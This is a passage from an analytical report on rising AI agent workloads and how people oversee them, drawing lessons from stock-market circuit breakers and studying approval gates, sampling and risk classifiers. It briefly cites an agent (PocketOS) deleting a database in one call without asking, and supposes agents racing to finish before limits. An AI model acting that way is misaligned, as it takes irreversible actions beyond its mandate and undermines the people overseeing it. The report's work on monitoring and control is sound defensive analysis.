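Removing the time agents spend waiting for people could by itself raise output up to fivefold, and the slow scenario requires only a fourfold increase in two years. A company that did this could still increase output in other ways, including by running more agents and using cheaper inference.

AI could also speed up the development of better agents. In a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In this process, AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next generation of systems. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Release dates are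 weak evidence of faster research, since a lab can develop several models together and choose when to launch each one. Kavukcuoglu also did not say that the process runs without people.

OpenAI has a more ambitious target. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, five months before the projection ends. Such a system could plan and run its own experiments, so the amount of work it did would no longer depend on how many instructions people had time to write. This is a company goal, though, and offers little evidence of how likely OpenAI is to meet it.

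The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published in April 2025. In March 2027, its fictional leading lab runs 200,000 copies of an agent that codes better than any human. By September, the lab runs 300,000 copies of a stronger agent, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The forecasters based these numbers on estimates of how much computing power such a lab would have and how much each copy would use.

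When the project later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events of March 2027 would happen in early 2028, still within the two-year projection. In 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, a twentieth of the scenario's first number, but it may have been running many more on other projects.

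### The case for slow growth

The best evidence for slow growth comes from Google DeepMind, whose chief credits AI with the lab's recent gains. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the lab's October safety report on that model, states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and in another that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

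This 88% could become a serious limit. Out of 100 code changes, 88 need a person. If people have no more time and spend as long as before on each change, they can still handle only 88, so all growth has to come from changes that don't need a person. For total changes to quadruple, the share that needs a person would have to fall to 22%. It would have to fall to 5.5% for sixteenfold growth and 1.4% for 64-fold growth.

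People could also review more changes by spending less time on each. The fivefold rise in commits at Anthropic suggests that something like this has happened there. The limit on how much agents can do therefore applies only if people keep giving each change as much attention as they do now.

DeepMind's report and Kavukcuoglu's interview could both be accurate. AI may have helped more with the later Gemini 4 models than with Argon, the first of the four. Or it may have saved researchers a lot of work while each improvement became harder to find, which would leave overall progress steady. The report deserves more weight because it draws on measurements of the whole research process, while the interview gives one executive's judgement.

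Agents also depend on knowledge that people haven't written down. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* describes the company's August 2025 survey, in which more than half of engineers said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check and keep those that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. One described a "cold start problem", in which explaining what they knew about their team's code could take longer than doing the job. Models have improved greatly since then, and the engineers expected the boundary between the tasks they delegated and those they kept to move. But unwritten knowledge may still slow adoption in companies that document less than a software firm does.

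Some researchers expect full automation to take much longer. Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. His estimates are a good reason to doubt forecasts like *AI 2027*, but a weaker reason to expect the slow scenario, because agents can produce 16 times as much code without being able to do every job, as long as there is enough work they can do.

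The fast scenario requires several favourable trends to continue together for two years. The middle scenario assumes slower growth than Anthropic has sustained since early 2025, so it is a reasonable planning assumption for heavy users there and at similar companies, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary firm.

### How typical the heavy user is

*Working with AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in November, gives some idea of how other companies use agents. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including startups, manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for range, so percentages from the sample don't describe the economy. All 58 used Claude, so the sample leaves out companies that had rejected it or never tried it.

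No account describes anything close to 424 hours of reading a week as normal. Many of the examples are small tools that update spreadsheets, draft meeting notes or chase documents. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80% automated jobs people had done by hand. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise roles, which takes longer than starting more agents. Experts sometimes resisted, and some tasks didn't get any faster.

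These companies do have heavy users, who create extra work for their colleagues. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the interviews, reports that a few enthusiasts send IT staff seven-page instructions written by AI, or have Claude email the whole company. Employees call these messages "Claude grenades". Each recipient needs ten minutes or more to work out what the sender wants from a message that took seconds to send. One fed-up colleague announced that they would not read the AI emails.

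A projection for one heavy user leaves out the reading that the user's agents create for other people. At 500 words a page, seven pages take about 15 minutes to read. Sending them to ten people creates two and a half hours of reading without adding to the sender's own load. A company could have modest use on average and still overload its IT or legal team, because a few people's agents send that team so much.

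The interviews also suggest that companies may not know how much their agents do. Huxiu describes an executive who found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. Employees without programming experience had built working software. One of them, a quality inspector at a chemical plant, learned from Claude that the language was called Python. Companies can't review tools they don't know exist, and the employees who built them may be unable to read the code.

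Faisal reports that some companies have responded by moving staff to bottlenecks such as code review and strategic decisions. At some law firms, junior and senior lawyers now review AI drafts together so that the juniors learn to judge them. This adds reviewer hours, but Huxiu reports that two thirds of the companies were also hiring less because of AI. A company that hires less can add reviewers only by taking people from other work.

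Anthropic has an interest in how readers see these figures. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the company's earlier workforce study, published when observers thought Anthropic could go public as soon as November. That is a reason to treat the starting load of 10.6 as a self-reported figure from an unusual company. For most workers, the load is probably well below 1 today, but it could pass 1 by 2028. A marketing employee at Anthropic starts at 0.3 and would pass 1 in under 21 months even in the slow scenario.

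### Forecasts that count agents

Businesses have also forecast the number of agents, but their record so far is poor. When Salesforce launched Agentforce in September 2024, it aimed for a billion agents in use by the end of 2025. By early December 2025, it had closed about 18,500 Agentforce deals, which would have needed to average about 54,000 agents each to meet the target. The target was more a sales ambition than a forecast, but it shows how much an agent count can differ from the number of customers who use the product.

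In 2025, the market research firm IDC forecast that there would be 1.3 billion agents by 2028, or about one for every three workers in a global workforce of around 3.6 billion. Microsoft sponsored the document containing the forecast. It sells software for building and managing agents, so it benefits if customers expect a lot of them.

That can't be compared with Anthropic's six agent hours per employee hour, because it counts agents rather than the hours they run. An agent that sorts one person's email each morning and a coding agent that runs day and night both count as one. If IDC's 1.3 billion agents each ran for 15 minutes a day, their total hours would equal those of 13.5 million agents running continuously. A forecast of review load needs the number of hours agents run and their output per hour, and neither forecast includes them.

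### Quantities that would tell the scenarios apart

The most useful number to follow is agent hours per employee hour, because Anthropic already has a method for measuring it. If output per agent hour stays the same, the ratio should grow like this from six in August 2026:

| Output doubles every | February 2027 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 96 |
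| 4 months | 17 | 48 | 384 |

Repeating the study in February 2027 could therefore distinguish the scenarios fairly well. The ratio may be off because employees work more than 40 hours a week, but that error largely cancels if the researchers use the same method. Tokens per person would be a good check on the assumption about output. For engineers, 8.5 million tokens a week in August 2026 would become 17, 34 or 68 million by August 2027, depending on the scenario.

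The share of code changes that need a person would show whether growth is coming from agents working alone. If DeepMind's share stays near 88% while total changes multiply, people are giving each change less time. If it falls towards 20%, agents are completing much more of the work alone. The time agents spend waiting is harder to interpret, because it drops both when agents need less help and when people approve requests faster without reading them.

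Companies can test whether review is keeping pace with output by planting known errors and recording what share of them reviewers catch. A steady share while output grows would mean that reviewers or their tools are keeping up. The distribution of output across employees matters too, since a rising average could come from a handful of people who each run hundreds of agents.

Counting interactive agents will also become a less reliable measure as more work moves to autonomous ones. If Anthropic turned half of its interactive sessions into scheduled jobs, the ratio would drop from six to three even though the agents did the same amount of work. A flat or falling ratio would therefore mean little unless the company also published how many hours its autonomous agents worked.

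## Circuit breakers in electronic trading

Long before companies used AI agents, exchanges had to deal with software that acts faster than people can supervise it. One of their main tools is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. US stock markets adopted the first ones after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% in a day. Regulators wanted a pause in which people could gather information instead of trading in a panic, according to the finance professor Hui Chen, whose research Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. By 2010, programs were placing so many of the orders that a crash could begin and largely reverse in 36 minutes.

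### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed that crash in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. The crash began with the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned.

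The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long it took. In a calm market, this rule keeps a large sale small relative to everyone else's trading. But when the selling leads others to trade more, the program sells faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. If it kept to its target, the whole market traded about 390,000 contracts in that time.

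A large sell order can cause a crash without any malfunction if there are too few buyers. According to regulators, the fund's selling program followed its instructions in the 2010 flash crash, although IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) quotes a former Goldman Sachs market-maker who blamed an algorithm that "went crazy". Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account's trades, found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund wanted to sell.

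By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. The exchange's software stops matching buyers with sellers if the next trades would move the price more than six index points, about 0.5% at the time. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

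The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, especially as the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, but one case can't prove it. Five seconds is long enough for other programs to send buy orders, though too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong.

The pause applied only to futures. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a share) kept falling, partly because small investors' stop orders were still being triggered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. They cancelled only trades at least 60% from the reference price, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier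 price did not have the sale cancelled.

Researchers still disagree about the fund's part in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against existing bids, while a later study found that half of its orders did. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence about the pause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

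The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one server when installing new software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old router function, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, its engineers moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

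From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on seven of eight servers. The technician missed the eighth, nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

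The old code was still on the eighth server. As it processed 212 customer orders, it kept sending smaller orders to the market long after the originals were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, around 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, so most of the time it took to stop the trading came after they had noticed them. They couldn't tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also collected positions from other sources. The firm's main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It raised no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

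Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop set at $2 million would have triggered within the first second, and even one set at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds.

Instead, Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC faulted the company for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight may have hesitated partly because disconnecting would have interrupted a large business, but each minute of diagnosis cost about $10 million on average.

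Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after a set loss, but the router had no such control.

### Controls on markets, stocks and orders

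US exchanges now have automatic controls at several levels. The broadest is the market-wide halt, which is based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), an industry study, explains how a halt takes place. Before the market opens, a shared data system calculates the three index values that would trigger a halt. It then receives a new index value every second. When the index reaches one of the three, the system sends a message to the exchanges without waiting for an official to decide that the market is in trouble, and the exchanges halt every stock and fund they list. After 15 minutes they start to reopen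 them, usually through an auction.

Price bands limit sudden price moves in individual stocks. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* dates their approval to 31 May 2012, two years after regulators introduced simpler single-stock breakers in response to the Flash Crash. The system calculates a reference price for each stock, normally its average over the past five minutes, and blocks trades outside a band around it. For large companies, the band is usually 5% above and below the reference price. If the stock's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

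Futures markets have much faster pauses. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, list the CME's rules for the E-mini as of July 2024. A move of 1.5 index points within a millisecond, or 4.5 within a second, stops trading for five seconds. With the index at about 5,500, those moves are 0.03% and 0.08%. The exchange reviews these limits monthly.

All of these controls respond to prices that have already moved. Pre-trade checks screen each order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires these checks of brokers with direct access to exchanges. A broker's software must reject an order if its price or size is outside set limits, if it appears to be a duplicate, or if it would take the customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit. The total limits matter because a faulty program can send thousands of orders that each look normal.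 The rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight was subject to this rule on the day of its loss. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. The department didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

European rules add controls that can stop a trading firm's own systems. Under the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, a firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at every venue immediately. Doing so prevents further trades but doesn't undo completed ones. The standards also require a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat the same kind of trade. At that limit, the system disables the strategy until a designated employee turns it back on.

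| Control | What sets it off | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Stops share trading for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Set the levels beforehand |
| Price band | A stock's price stays at the edge of its band | Pauses that stock for five minutes | Set the bands beforehand |
| Futures pause | A large move within a millisecond or second | Pauses the contract for five seconds | Review the limits monthly |
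| Pre-trade check | An order or running total exceeds a limit | Rejects the order | Set the limits and certify the controls |
| EU repetition limit | A strategy repeats too many times | Disables the strategy | Decide whether to restart it |
| EU stop function | Usually a person's decision | Cancels outstanding orders | Decide when to use it |

The first five act without a person. The March 2020 halts show the difference this makes, because one large venue, the CME, still relied on people. It did not receive the automatic halt messages for stocks, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute each time. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 4,400 contracts traded during these delays.

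### How well halts have worked

The most thorough test of the market-wide halt came on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on each day, and more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading. On 16 March, the index reached the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. All the stocks in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

The MWCB Working Group found that second-to-second price jumps were unusually large before the halts and shrank soon after trading resumed. It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and their industry's regulatory body, advised by trading firms and banks, so it was largely judging its members' own rules. The jumps might have shrunk even without a halt. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, including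 a 12% fall on 16 March. The halts may still have worked, because they are meant to give traders time to think, and traders may reasonably decide that prices should be lower.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to separate the effect of the halts from that of the pandemic by comparing how different groups of observations changed. It found that immediately after trading resumed, prices moved more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. A short burst of volatility followed by calm would fit both this study and the exchanges' report.

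Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Price bands worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened far lower after sharp falls abroad. The bands caused 1,278 trading halts, according to The Trade. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that more than 1,000 of the day's halts, about 85%, involved ETFs. Some of these funds traded far below the value of the investments they held.

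The fall in the market explains only some of this. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the ETF pauses occurred because trading surged and the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew. The New York Stock Exchange also opened its market by hand that morning. Traders value an ETF from the prices of what it holds, so late or unreliable share prices make ETFs harder to value. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made the problems worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

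The rule also sometimes set the wrong reference price. When nobody traded a security in its opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the opening buy and sell quotes. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but in the confusion its opening quotes are $30 to buy and $50 to sell. The reference price is then $40, and a 5% band allows trades only between $38 and $42. Any attempt to trade at the correct price would halt the fund, so the breaker could block a return to normal prices. Exchanges later found that most halts occurred in securities with no opening trade, and the SEC approved a correction that took effect in July 2016.

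In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, two of the breaker's first four days, and regulators suspended it. Wang, Kim and colleagues examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and judged the breaker unfavourably. Its threshold was tighter than the American one, even though Chinese shares normally moved more. The two levels were also so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had reason to hurry before the market closed.

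### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists call this rush the "magnet effect", because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in theory that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would and so make price swings larger. Subrahmanyam also considered a breaker that halts both a main market and a smaller one. In that case, traders move to the smaller market, where prices become more volatile, while the main market becomes less volatile but harder to trade in.

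*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market that has a circuit breaker with an identical one that doesn't. In the model, investors who hold shares during a halt can't sell them if the news gets worse. As a halt becomes more likely, investors want to hold fewer shares, so the price has to fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

They then used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how the market behaved as it approached the next threshold. As the model predicted, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased. But a market that has fallen nearly 7% in a day has usually had very bad news, which could produce the same pattern without a breaker. The historical data can't rule this out because, unlike the model, they include no version of the market without a breaker for comparison.

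The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. Its evidence comes from actual halts, but there were only four, and three came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush, especially on 16 March. The magnet effect is therefore plausible and fits the futures data, but nobody has shown how much damage it does.

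The size of the effect probably depends on the design of the breaker. Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as price falls. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical study, found that basing halts on volatility instead of a price level reduces the effect. But regulators still have little research to guide them. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe breakers as "ill-understood and understudied", although they are the standard tool for containing runs on a market.

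Very short pauses may have drawbacks too. Winkelmann and Yao studied E-mini prices around 69 announcements of US inflation figures between January 2020 and October 2025. Fourteen of them triggered a pause within two seconds, and the pause usually lasted five seconds. Inflation news should move the price, so they estimated how large a move each announcement justified. They based these estimates on the 55 announcements without a pause, relating price moves to how far inflation differed from forecasts and to the level of public attention to inflation.

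Thirty seconds after the announcement, the price differed significantly from the estimate in seven of the 14 cases with a pause, compared with five of the 55 without one. In all seven it had moved too far. Winkelmann and Yao suggest that traders may treat the pause itself as news.

However, the announcements with pauses were also more surprising. Inflation typically missed the forecast by 0.20 percentage points in those cases and 0.07 in the others. If large surprises move prices more than proportionally, an estimate based mostly on small surprises would make the response to large ones look excessive even if the pause had no effect. The study is a reason to be careful with sensitive triggers, but it doesn't show that pauses cause overshooting.

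Despite these doubts, regulators and exchanges have mostly kept the system and fixed its weak points. After March 2020, the CME widened its overnight price limits from 5% to 7% to match the first threshold for stocks, and added a two-minute pause when prices move 3.5% within an hour. After a 7% or 13% halt, it now reopens its stock index futures five minutes before stocks, so that traders have some prices to work from. The MWCB Working Group recommended making the market-wide thresholds permanent and requiring more firms to test every year how they respond to a halt.

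### How AI agents differ from markets

Circuit breakers depend on features of markets that most AI agents lack, most obviously a price. The S&P 500 summarises the trading of millions of people in one number, which a computer can check every second. A company can count its agents' actions, errors or spending, but none of these reliably shows harm. A rule triggered by a burst of activity would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which took a single call. Even the price bands went wrong in 2015 because of a bad reference price, and agents' normal behaviour is harder to define than a fair price.

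Markets also have central venues. Every E-mini trade goes through the CME's software, so stopping that software stops all E-mini trading at once, and orders can wait safely until it restarts. Agents act through many tools, such as email services, code repositories and payment systems, which belong to different companies. Blocking one tool still leaves an agent free to try others. Pausing an agent can also do harm if it is halfway through moving data from one system to another.

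An exchange records which account sent each order. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the Flash Crash to the second because their data identified the buyer and seller in every trade. A company, by contrast, may not know about all of its agents, and when several share a login, its records may not show which one took an action. Knight had a similar problem on a small scale, since one account collected positions from several sources and staff couldn't trace each position to its source.

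The law also requires US brokers to check orders before they reach the market, and the SEC can punish brokers whose controls are inadequate. Knight paid $12 million to settle such a case, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it usually does not apply to an agent that edits a company's code or answers its email. Knight's own review shows that legal duties also have limits.

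Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades afterwards because they hold the records of both sides and can act before the shares and money change hands. No similar authority can cancel an email, a leaked password or a physical delivery. Where reversal is possible, it depends on preparation by whoever runs the system, such as the separate backups that saved PocketOS's data. Even in markets, cancellation has not covered all losses, and Knight and the investors who sold at half price still lost money.

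AI agents are easier to stop than markets in one respect. A market halt prevents thousands of people from making trades they may urgently need, which causes the magnet effect. A company's own agents lose nothing by waiting. They might still rush to finish before a limit if their training or instructions reward completed work, though not for the same reason as investors, who are trying to protect their savings.

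### Lessons that carry over

Pre-action checks are the trading safeguard that carries over best to AI agents, because they need only software between the agent and the tools it uses, not a price or a central exchange. Knight's loss shows that these checks have to cover totals as well as single actions. If an agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $100 each gets stuck in a loop and issues a $100 refund every second, it will pay out $360,000 in an hour without breaking that rule. A total limit of $5,000 would stop it after 50 refunds.

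The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left Knight's router with those that entered it. The same check works for agents whenever the amount of work is known in advance. If 212 customers ask for refunds, a 213th refund is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if the total is still below the limit.

Automatic pauses are useful where harm builds up over many actions. They need a direct connection to the system that carries out those actions. Knight's limit was shown on a screen but did not stop its orders, and relying on a telephone call delayed the CME by a minute. Pauses also need sensible thresholds. If the number of emails an agent sends normally varies threefold from day to day, a limit at twice the average will stop it during ordinary work. After enough false alarms, staff may raise the limit without much thought or turn it off. A company can reduce this risk by testing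 a proposed threshold on its past records. It can also test the pause itself before it is needed, as the shared data systems for US stocks do four times a year.

Knight's experience also suggests stopping a faulty system before looking for the cause, unless stopping it would be dangerous. Knight's technicians had to diagnose the fault while the system was sending more than a thousand orders a second, and their attempted repair made the problem worse. The company has to authorize someone in advance to stop the system, since a technician who fears being blamed for lost business may wait too long.

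Markets are a less direct guide to restarting an agent than to halting one. After a halt, an exchange reopens automatically through an auction, and by then thousands of traders have had time to reconsider their orders. Pausing an agent doesn't lead to any similar reconsideration. If it resumes with the same instructions and the same mistaken belief, it will probably repeat the action that triggered the pause. The EU's repetition limit is a closer model, because software stops the strategy and a designated employee decides whether it should run again.

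A human decision of this kind takes time, so it works only if pauses are rare. If a company's agents set off as many pauses in a day as the price bands did on 24 August 2015, and a person spent ten minutes considering each restart, staff would need 213 hours to review them all.

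## Human approval and sampling of agent actions

Unlike exchanges, companies that run AI agents often ask people to judge the work itself by approving actions or plans, or by checking some of the results. The table applies four such designs to the earlier fleet, which takes 600 actions an hour and has one reviewer. The shares and review times are illustrative.

| Design | What reaches the person each hour | Time for each | Review load | Load at ten times as many actions |
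|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 600 requests | 30 seconds | 5 | 50 |
| Approve risky actions | 30 requests (5%) | 2 minutes | 1 | 10 |
| Approve plans | 10 plans (one per 60 actions) | 5 minutes | 0.8 | 8, or 0.8 if each plan covers 600 actions |
| Check a random sample | 6 actions (1%) | 5 minutes | 0.5 | 5, or 0.5 if the share drops to 0.1% |

Reviewing plans and samples of actions can keep a person's workload steady as agents do more, but only because the person sees a smaller share of what the agents do.

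### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

In an experiment by the company, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

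The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the commands were easier to recognise than many real dangers, such as a setup script with a harmless name. Even if developers caught three times as large a share on their own projects, they would miss more than half.

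Many users had already turned off many of the approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A company that believes its developers approve every action should therefore check their settings.

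Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code before that change. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times.

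Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder drew a less favorable conclusion from the same study, that experienced users grant agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but only to 9% of turns.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Most of these look like ordinary steering. They show that someone was paying attention at that moment, but they don't measure how often an interruption prevented harm.

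Watching an agent gets harder as its turns get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 90 actions in 45 minutes, and few people will watch them all.

The agent can also stop and ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking is an efficient form of escalation because it needs a person's attention only when a question arises. But it depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure, and the PocketOS agent didn't ask before it deleted the database.

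Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, so people appeared less involved in the work that is hardest to check. These classifications are guesses based on partial information, and customers may review work later in ways Anthropic can't see. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, which is the most useful figure for designing an approval gate.

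### Approving only risky actions

If a person approves only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, a fleet that takes 600 actions an hour sends about five requests an hour. At ten minutes each, they take the reviewer about 48 minutes, a load of 0.8. At 12,000 actions an hour, there would be 96 requests, and reviewing them with the same care would take 16 hours, a load of 16. Escalating by risk therefore lets a reviewer cover more actions, but the load still rises in proportion to the number of actions.

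It also requires someone, or more often a program, to decide which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which Emre Turan published in June 2026, tests how well a program can do this. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set is deliberately difficult and includes disguised deletion commands as well as harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the rest. Any action that scores at or above a chosen threshold goes to a person.

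The moderate agreement mentioned earlier, a kappa of 0.52, comes from this set, but the three reviewers weren't people. A language model played a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers would agree on 40% of their pairs of judgements by chance and actually agree on 71%, kappa is 0.31 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the disagreement is largely about how much risk to accept. A company can settle that with a written policy. This kappa doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

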